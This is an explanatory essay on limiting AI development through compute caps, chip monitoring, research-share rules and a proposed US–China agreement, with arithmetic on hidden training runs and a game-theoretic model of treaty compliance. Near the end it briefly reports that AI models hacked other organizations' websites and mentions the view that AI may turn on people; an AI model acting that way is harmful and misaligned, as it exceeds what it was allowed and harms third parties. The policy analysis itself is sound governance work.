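The most complete proposal for a numerical cap comes from MIRI, the nonprofit behind Cankaya's design for monitoring chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to halt AI progress before AI can automate AI research, and to keep it halted for decades if necessary, while people continue to use existing models.

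| What the draft treaty restricts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model without approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training a new model at all | 10^24 FLOP |
| Keeping chips outside declared, monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents |

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

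These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap, and Grok-3 took over a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They set a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. A treaty can't recall the downloaded copies, but it could stop people from making large improvements to them.

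Any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would count as a "covered chip cluster". Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters within its borders, register them, and bring them into declared sites. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors present. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The coalition would have to approve every transfer of chips in advance, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The rules would affect hardly any individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

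### Why the two limits depend on each other

Suppose someone hides 16 H100s and trains a model on them in secret. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each. Together they do:

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their peak speed. Either way, the hidden run is slow enough to give investigators a good chance of finding it.

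The same calculation for larger clusters shows why a cap on runs is not enough:

| Chips in use | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

If the treaty let people keep 1,000 chips unmonitored, a hidden run could exceed the cap on training runs within a month. A large data center could exceed it in a working day, so inspectors would have to monitor large sites continuously. A cluster limit without a cap on runs would fail too, since developers could train runs of any size at the declared sites. Negotiators who changed either limit would have to reconsider the other. If they raised the cluster limit to 160 chips, for example, a hidden run would take six months to exceed the cap.

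The table also shows a weak point in the draft. The limit on further training of existing models is ten times lower than the cap on new ones, so 16 hidden chips could reach it in six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Someone with a downloaded frontier model could therefore break the treaty much more easily than someone training one from scratch.

### Better algorithms erode the cap

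Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes nine times as much compute today. To hold capability steady, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 16 hidden chips could reach in under seven months. To restore the five-year wait, it would also have to cut the cluster limit to fewer than two chips, about as many as a well-equipped hobbyist has.

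A patient cheater would delay training, because a later run with better hardware and methods can overtake an earlier one. Epoch AI has studied how long a run is worth continuing before that happens. With 16 chips and algorithms that improve threefold a year, the best length is about 11 months, so someone with five years to spare would do best to wait four years before starting. The run would use less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the cap, but it would be worth about 16 times as much as a five-year run with today's methods.

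How long a cap lasts depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Frontier runs are probably now around 10^27 FLOP, since Grok-3 passed 10^26 in early 2025 and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of that size with today's methods after:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until a legal run matches today's frontier |
|---|---|
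| 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years |
| 6-fold | 4 years |

The top row might be closer to what would happen under the MIRI draft, because the cap would restrict experiments as well. Researchers could try an unapproved method only in runs below 10^22 FLOP. Some improvements might also work only at large scale, and those would be of little use under the cap. But a single invention can bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as almost two years of ordinary progress would.

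Recent evidence suggests the erosion could be fast. Magic's $500,000 training run, which matched the base version of a leading Chinese model, would have been near or below the cap. At rental prices of a few dollars per chip-hour, that sum buys roughly 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, depending on the chip and the precision. A cap with no control over methods would have let the run go ahead, but under the draft, Magic would still have needed approval, and inspectors could have refused any method that wasn't on their list.

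The obvious fix is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. The draft lets the head of the technical body do this immediately when there is a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Either country could therefore block the reductions needed to keep the cap effective. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would at least give some warning, since inspectors could see how capable models trained with a given amount of compute had become.

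### Training after the main run

Developers now gain a lot of capability after pretraining, for example through the reinforcement learning behind much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. A cap therefore has to count all the training a model receives, or a developer could stop just under the limit and continue training in a second run. California's law already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

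The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop some of this. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 in total for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. Both figures are rounded, but the difference suggests that the additional training was well above the limit.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, would be harder to stop. As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of answers therefore takes about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that requires approval. 16 H100s could do it in two days. The model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers was about this size. Distillation mostly spreads existing capabilities,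 but these would be substantial under a treaty that left today's strongest models running.

A developer can also use more compute without adding any training FLOP, by letting a finished model reason for longer or having many copies work together. Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticizes rules based on single models partly for this reason, since powerful systems now combine several models with other software. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on where the extra inference happens. If it serves customers, a system's abilities depend partly on how much compute each user can afford. If developers use it inside the company to produce training material for the next model, a law can count it toward the cap, as the EU does with synthetic data.

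In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so their treaty mainly restricts training. That assumption looks much weaker now that OpenAI says it has an automated research intern. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, the rules must also cover what people use it for, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A cap adopted in 2027 would probably need rules on use and this monitoring from the start.

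### Training across several sites

The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they sit together, share a fast connection, or work on the same task over a network. Someone who split a run among twenty garages would therefore still break the treaty, but would be much harder to catch.

Developers may already be able to break the MIRI draft's cap by splitting a training run across sites. The largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, but with frontier runs at 10^27 FLOP, that is 10^24 FLOP. Splitting is a poor way to train a frontier model because the chips must keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, and the links between sites are slow. If slow links waste half the chips' time, twenty sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices.

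Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that this could force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centers. They consider limiting the connections between groups of chips a promising fix. The chips in a group of 128, for example, might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. A slow link can handle running a model for customers, which mostly means sending text in and out, but ordinary training across several groups would stall.

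Reinforcement learning may get around this limit more easily than pretraining. Much of its compute goes into having the model attempt problems, and separate groups can do that independently, sending back text and occasionally receiving an updated model. Better methods for compressing updates would also weaken the limit, so the draft bans research into training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored sites.

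Another approach is to make each data center account for its chips' time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s that each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so it would have to account for over 90% of them to show that it hadn't broken the cap. A site with 100,000 would have to account for 99%. Across the 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, a forbidden run would use about 1/50,000 of a month's compute. A higher cap would be much easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous models.

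### Limiting a developer's research compute

Some of these problems disappear if the limit applies to everything a developer does to improve AI, instead of to single runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposed that developers spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. Developers couldn't evade the limit by splitting a run, because all the pieces would count toward the 5%.

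They also suggested that developers wait, perhaps until nine months after training ends, before using a new model for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legally required delay of 60 to 90 days and voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

On December 8, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines both ideas. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope it might gain a year or so, which they call "quite optimistic". They want the bill to pass and have advised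 one of its sponsors.

Unlike a cap on training runs, a cap on the share of compute used for research allows more research compute as the developer's total grows. In 2025, OpenAI was using about half of its compute for research. A law limiting that share to 25% would have halved its research compute, but at the rate the company was growing, research compute would have returned to its previous level in six months. To keep research compute from growing, officials would have to lower the percentage every year or also limit the number of chips.

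Even this approach can depend on a FLOP threshold. SB 27 exempts models below 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model under the threshold to beat the older, larger ones that the delay would allow. Developers could then do their research with small new models and avoid much of the law. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, though the law might then cover the smaller companies that Sacks wants to protect.

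### Should the limit extend to research?

The MIRI draft would also restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or reduces the compute it needs, along with work on faster AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would classify each restricted topic as banned or allowed under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

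This is the most controversial part of the proposal, for good reasons. Much AI research is hard to classify as either general or specialized. A training method that someone invents for a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot, and its inventor may not know that in advance. Officials would have to decide which research counts as general, and they could use that power to favor their own country's companies. In the United States, the rule might also violate the right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

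Enforcement would be harder than for chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The treaty would let inspectors interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

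A limit on training runs would also mean losing some research. To reduce that loss, IFP, a Washington think tank, would restrict particular kinds of automated AI research only if they crossed a danger threshold, and would then redirect the compute and staff to other uses, such as new applications. Amodei supports some limits on pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

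Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a treaty that limits only compute will become less effective as algorithms improve, until inspectors have to monitor home computers or give up. They would rather restrict the work of thousands of specialists than monitor everyone's devices. They point out that biologists agreed among themselves in 1975 not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, and that an international center paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work after the Soviet Union collapsed.

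Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on how long the limit is meant to last. A cap seems unlikely to stay effective for several decades if research continues, even at the slowest rate in the table above. For a pause of two or three years, a cap could probably work without a research ban if it started well below the frontier and also covered later training and the use of existing models for AI research. The main risk would then be a sudden discovery like the transformer, and governments might reasonably accept that risk to avoid policing what scientists may study.

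## What would a complete agreement require, and could rivals keep it?

Limits on chips and limits on training runs depend on each other, and neither appeals to a country whose rival doesn't adopt them too. The most detailed recent attempt to combine them is Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, which published the story, recommends this future but doesn't predict it.

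A ten-year delay would clearly be meaningful, but it is doubtful whether two rivals would keep the agreement that long. In a recent economic model, keeping it gets harder every month unless the agreement also limits new chips.

### Plan A, step by step

The plan starts slowly, according to *Executive summary*, a digest by the blogger hardlyworking1. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops new training runs while negotiations continue. Developers can keep running their existing models.

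The next step is to count the chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both countries would send inspectors to check. Investigators would trace older chips through sales records. The plan projects that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Outsiders have located far fewer so far, but governments could demand records that outsiders never see.

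Owners then move their chips into licensed data centers, where the other country's auditors can check what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

Developers also have to publish how they train their models and what they do on their research computers, but they keep the finished models and their customers' conversations private. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that publishing this information would let outsiders spot unsafe practices, let the public see what values a company was training into its AI, and let other companies and countries catch up so that no one had a monopoly.

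Publication also removes much of the reward for inventing better algorithms, as intended. The plan is for AI to improve through additional chips instead, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, but no one can erase an algorithm once it is known. Under the plan, training resumes in the early 2030s with a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.

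They pause development in about 2035, when AI is roughly as good as the best human experts. During the five-year pause, enormous numbers of these AIs work on how to make a superintelligence safe. Development restarts in 2040, but the pause can continue if the safety problems are still unsolved.

Plan A delays AGI by much less than ten years. Under the plan, AI becomes as good as the best human experts by about 2035, perhaps five years later than it otherwise would, and that is AGI by almost any definition. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The plan also doesn't require fewer data centers. Compute keeps growing, and by 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year.

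### What it would cost, and its chances

The equipment for checking compliance is cheap by the industry's standards. The authors estimate it would cost less than $10 billion at first, then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. At Epoch AI's figure for typical data-center costs, that is $44 million to $440 million per gigawatt. The initial halt to training could be far more expensive, because investors wouldn't know when or whether it would end.

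The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He favors the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The newsletter writer Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a slightly lower range for the individual authors, 3% to 15%. He also cites their estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 10% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it intact for a decade.

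### What happens if only one country pauses?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled what an agreement like Plan A would need. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts with a leading country that stops improving its AI while a follower six months behind keeps improving its own. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows.

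In the model, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its starting pace, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose it starts 100 points behind and has been gaining about 17 points a month, 13 of them by copying. Once it has closed half the gap, copying gives it fewer than 7 points a month. Near the end, it gains only the 3 or 4 points a month that come from its own research. The first 50 points take about four months and the last 50 take about eight.

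However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculates that for both to be true, the follower must get about four fifths of its initial progress from copying. If Chinese developers copy less than that and do more of their own research, a paused American lead would run out sooner.

In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. China's participation therefore makes little difference in the first year. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, while a joint pause can continue, and after 36 months the risk falls to about 2%. All these figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption,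 pausing alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

A country can also slow down without stopping. In the model, a rule that leaves 5% of compute for capability research and reserves 25% for safety lowers the risk from 80% to 41%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed the same split for American developers. But a rule that makes researchers use older models raises the risk to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. California's SB 27 would combine both kinds of rule. Gan's result is a reason to rely more on the compute cap than on the delay in using newer models.

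### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret, the leader has to discover this and restart its own program before the follower overtakes it. The leader has 12 months to do this if the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarts after two years. The time shrinks even though neither country's AI has improved, because the follower keeps installing chips during the pause and its secret program would therefore run faster.

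Gan then asks whether each country would still want to comply. In the main example, each country scores 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. A cheater that gets caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches:

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The less time inspectors have, the faster they need to work to keep that chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, since that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

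| Months into the pause | Time before the follower overtakes | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Cost if monitoring is half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than keep the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. It doesn't necessarily fail then, because the calculation no longer applies once the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could overtake its rival. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Cooperation lasts only 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its program, and 25.5 months if both countries are required to do the same safety research.

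A 32% chance of detection is also a weak guarantee. It deters a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. By the same arithmetic, a 90% chance of detection would cost each country about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Gan's calibration is illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The example's values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with the 80% risk of catastrophe from racing, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader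 restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first.

The time to respond gets shorter as long as compute grows and a secret program can use it. This trend is more reliable than the dates. Plan A's main pause is meant to last 60 months.

### Why the agreement needs a limit on new chips

A pause that restricts only how people use chips therefore weakens with time. If neither country could add compute, a secret program launched in the third year would run no faster than one launched on the first day, and the time to respond would stay the same. In the main example of Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The world's compute now doubles about every nine months, so the time to respond would probably shrink more slowly than in the main example.

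An agreement's prospects depend on how much compute a potential cheater has. An American ban on new data centers would not slow a secret Chinese program, though it would reassure China about a secret American one. A joint cap on chip production would limit both. The existing gap in compute also makes an agreement more feasible. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the base price of monitoring, no agreement could begin.

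That result is a problem for Plan A, whose open research is meant to let other countries catch up. By 2035 the United States and China might be nearly equal. Any secret advance would then put the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how large a decisive lead must be. If a six-month lead is decisive, Gan finds that cooperation never works at the base price. If the lead must be 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or conditions in which a lead of a year or two wouldn't be decisive.

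### What if unused compute piles up?

Growth in compute would also make the end of an agreement more dangerous. Kokotajlo worries that if a deal collapsed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times more compute than when it began and would race toward superintelligence much faster than if they had never stopped. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

Under Gan's equations, getting from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes 18 months at full speed. If developers pause at the Automated Coder while compute keeps growing, it takes 11 months after a one-year pause, 6.5 months after a two-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause. Plan A pauses at a later stage, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But a pause followed by a similar speedup would delay the most dangerous period and leave people far less time to react during it.

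Unpublished research could pile up along with the chips, as one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out.

Plan A proposes that each country put its new data centers where the other could easily destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If one side breaks the agreement, the data centers are destroyed and both sides lose the compute they added under it. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

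This might deter cheating, but relying on it is risky. Friedman points out that countries with nuclear weapons can strike back after an attack, while these data centers would be exposed, so a false alarm could tempt one side to act first. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts, who often disagree, would have to judge whether an AI project has become dangerous. China might also destroy both countries' data centers simply because it thought its own economy depended on them less than its rival's did.

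Other commenters would rather limit the supply of chips. One, who worked on the scenario, thinks heavy restrictions might delay AGI by 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms keep improving. Another proposes dismantling chip factories and their equipment, and expects that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The author's main worry was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else was making progress.

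A limit on chips looks like the better answer to this problem. It reduces the jump at the end of an agreement and preserves the time to respond during it, without requiring any bombing. But it would deprive Plan A of much of the economic growth that is supposed to make the agreement popular.

### Hidden chips and published ideas

Even if an agreement limits declared chips, a country might hide others. Plan A describes a scenario in which a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. Plan A estimates that, with so little compute, the secret project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

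Better algorithms would shorten that time, and under Plan A the secret project could read everyone else's research. Regulators would therefore block methods that would speed up progress too much. According to a commenter, one of the plan's authors has conceded on a podcast that the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come more from this regulation than from transparency.

Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. They imagine an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that turns out to improve its models. By the time the American regulator has discussed it with the Indian one, other companies have copied the method, and the president is too busy to object. Chips and factories are easier to control because they are physical. This criticism is reasonable, and it is another reason to rely more on limiting chip supply, unless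 governments ban the research itself, as the MIRI draft would.

### Would either country want to stay in?

Friedman mainly objects that two countries can face the same danger without having a bargain they both prefer. Plan A appeals to China because it provides access to American research and time to catch up, but Washington would find those terms hardest to accept. If the United States kept its lead, the agreement would look to Beijing like a way of holding China back. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

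The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, publishes a bleaker version of this argument, in which both countries share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so each keeps racing even when catastrophe is likely. That argument describes a country deciding alone. Gan's example includes the same temptation to race, but inspections can still make cooperation worthwhile if governments value survival enough and can afford to catch cheaters.

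Some American opponents think China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. It adds that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down. The difference in legal systems is a strong argument against an agreement that each country enforces on itself, but a weaker one against Plan A, which puts foreign auditors in the data centers. Plan A also expects China to agree because it is behind the United States, and a tie is better than losing.

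That reason disappears if China doesn't expect to lose. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and says it may not last, given China's strength in electricity, robots and much of manufacturing. Kokotajlo's colleagues replied that in that case the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is fair, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time. That seems most likely after an accident that frightens both, or while neither is sure who will win.

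### Inspectors, disputes and trust

The plan describes its system as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that the countries would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. They would also have to believe that inspectors weren't using their visits to spy. Friedman says that, by the plan's own assessment, much of the necessary equipment doesn't exist and important work on it is behind schedule or hasn't begun. The story allows about three years to get from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

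The plan is vaguest about what happens when the two sides disagree. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The U.S. president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should provide a procedure for settling disputes, especially when the alternative is for the two sides to destroy each other's most valuable investments.

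The authors reply that even this would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better procedure. It would be an improvement if the agreement survived, but disputes like this could come up every few months for ten years, and any one could end it. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, visits to declared civilian sites, and shared tests for specific dangers, and treat Plan A as a distant goal.

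### Who would hold the power?

Equipment that lets auditors monitor chips could also let a government monitor its citizens. By the critic's account, Plan A would allow at most 100,000 of the world's H100-equivalents, which could number as many as 100 billion, to run AI services guaranteed to keep no record of what users ask. It would also ban more advanced models that people can download and run themselves. If most of the economy depends on AI, very little of life would be beyond the government's reach.

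The authors reply that power would be even more concentrated without the agreement, because one or two companies might control superintelligence and nobody outside them could see how they had trained it. Under Plan A, many companies in several countries would have equally good AI. They also say the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on downloadable models.

But a government that likes the monitoring may not want the privacy protections. As another commenter points out, any plan that limits the power of the governments carrying it out has a similar version without those limits, and those governments would prefer that version. China has no obvious reason to insist on privacy for Americans, or the United States on privacy for Chinese citizens. Each country's own politics would have to produce those protections.

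### What people would give up

Even IFP, which would slow some AI research, warns against doing so lightly because of the benefits people would lose. Scher and colleagues admit that their much stricter treaty would also hurt industry and financial markets. A long delay also has risks. Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that AI might otherwise help prevent.

Plan A is meant to reduce the benefits lost to delay by allowing a great deal of progress before the pause. Alexander thinks it could bring a cure for cancer by 2035, sooner than many people who oppose any slowdown expect one. That is an answer to critics who think AI will improve gradually, but not to those who expect superintelligence in 2030 and think it will probably be safe, because by their forecast the plan would give up ten years of its benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions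 AI is more likely than not to turn on people, but anyone who puts the risk at 1% or 2% could reasonably reject the plan even if it worked perfectly.

### Where governments and companies stand

The United States and China have no agreement to limit compute or pause AI development. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing during a visit from May 13 to 15, 2026. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the meeting made discussion of AI more pragmatic. China officially supports international cooperation on AI safety but insists on sovereignty and its right to develop. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

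American developers have moved further than either government. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations' websites, and both paused some training. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's chief scientist also favored coordinating a slowdown. About 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking that the government have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown with other countries.

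Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast in August that he regretted writing a story in which almost nothing important happens before a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because that is politically easier and would make a deal more likely. He also expects that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China. Gan's model supports acting first for a limited time, because on its assumptions the United States could stop for up to a year before China overtook it. The United States could use that time to persuade China to stop too.

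## Do local restrictions make stronger limits more likely or less?

A national limit on compute, let alone an agreement with China, needs far more political support than a county ban. Some people who want to delay AGI back local restrictions in the hope that each one will make the next easier to pass. Others expect local fights to use up the support that stronger limits would need. There is decent evidence that local opposition has led to larger restrictions on data centers, but very little that it has made limits on AI itself more or less likely.

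### How a small ban could lead to larger ones

Some supporters of the Sanders bill concede that it would buy little time by itself, but they believe passing it would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously, and might discourage young researchers from working on AGI. Lawmakers who had banned construction because AI was dangerous would also have a reason to close loopholes as developers found them. Some supporters imagine a similar treaty, in which countries would first ban something modest with the stated aim of preventing AGI, then ban more as they learned what that aim required.

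Whether a local ban makes stronger limits more likely depends on whether it aims to limit computing power. A council that pauses data centers to write noise and zoning standards has met its goal once it has written them, and its reasons for the pause don't support a limit on training runs. Purser makes a similar point about Denver in Asterisk. The city adopted its moratorium over land use and electricity, though Sanders cited it as vindication of his own proposal.

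Local fights also build organizations. Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups in early 2026, more than twice as many as before, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) credits this movement with driving Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to propose a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch has an interest in claiming credit, and in the video announcing his bill, Sanders talked mostly about lost jobs, billionaires and superintelligence. But local campaigns probably explain why he chose to ban the construction of data centers.

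People who worry about AGI have few supporters of their own. The largest AI safety protest in American history drew about 200 people to San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 attendees spoke against a proposed data center, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer dropped the project.

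One reader of Purser's article thinks the Sanders bill could bring these groups together. People worried about electricity costs would hear about the risks of advanced AI from someone who took their worries seriously. The reader compares this with the movement for more housing, in which libertarians and socialists work toward the same goal for different reasons.

### How local bans could get in the way

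Masley worries that backing a moratorium will be enough for a politician to satisfy voters who want something done about AI. A second bill to regulate AI models may then seem unnecessary. Voters may also see a data-center ban as tough on AI and model regulation as soft on it, even if the ban doesn't affect training runs.

He also thinks the environmental campaign encourages people to dismiss AI. Someone who believes a chatbot wastes a shocking amount of water on nonsense will find it hard to believe that its successors could be dangerously capable. If restrictions also make AI slower and more expensive for the public while training continues, people will have less experience of what the newest models can do.

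Another critic of the Sanders bill fears that opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks, could cite the moratorium as proof that AI safety is left-wing environmentalism under another name. Later proposals to limit compute would then have to overcome that reputation. This critic would ideally like the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail. Purser thinks the bill might make AI safety a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties, or it might push Republicans to think harder about their own policy.

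Local bans could also make a later limit harder to enforce, even if they made it more popular. Frontier training now happens at a few enormous sites, and Masley points out that pressure to use smaller buildings would make training harder to find. Pushing construction abroad would put more of it beyond the reach of American law.

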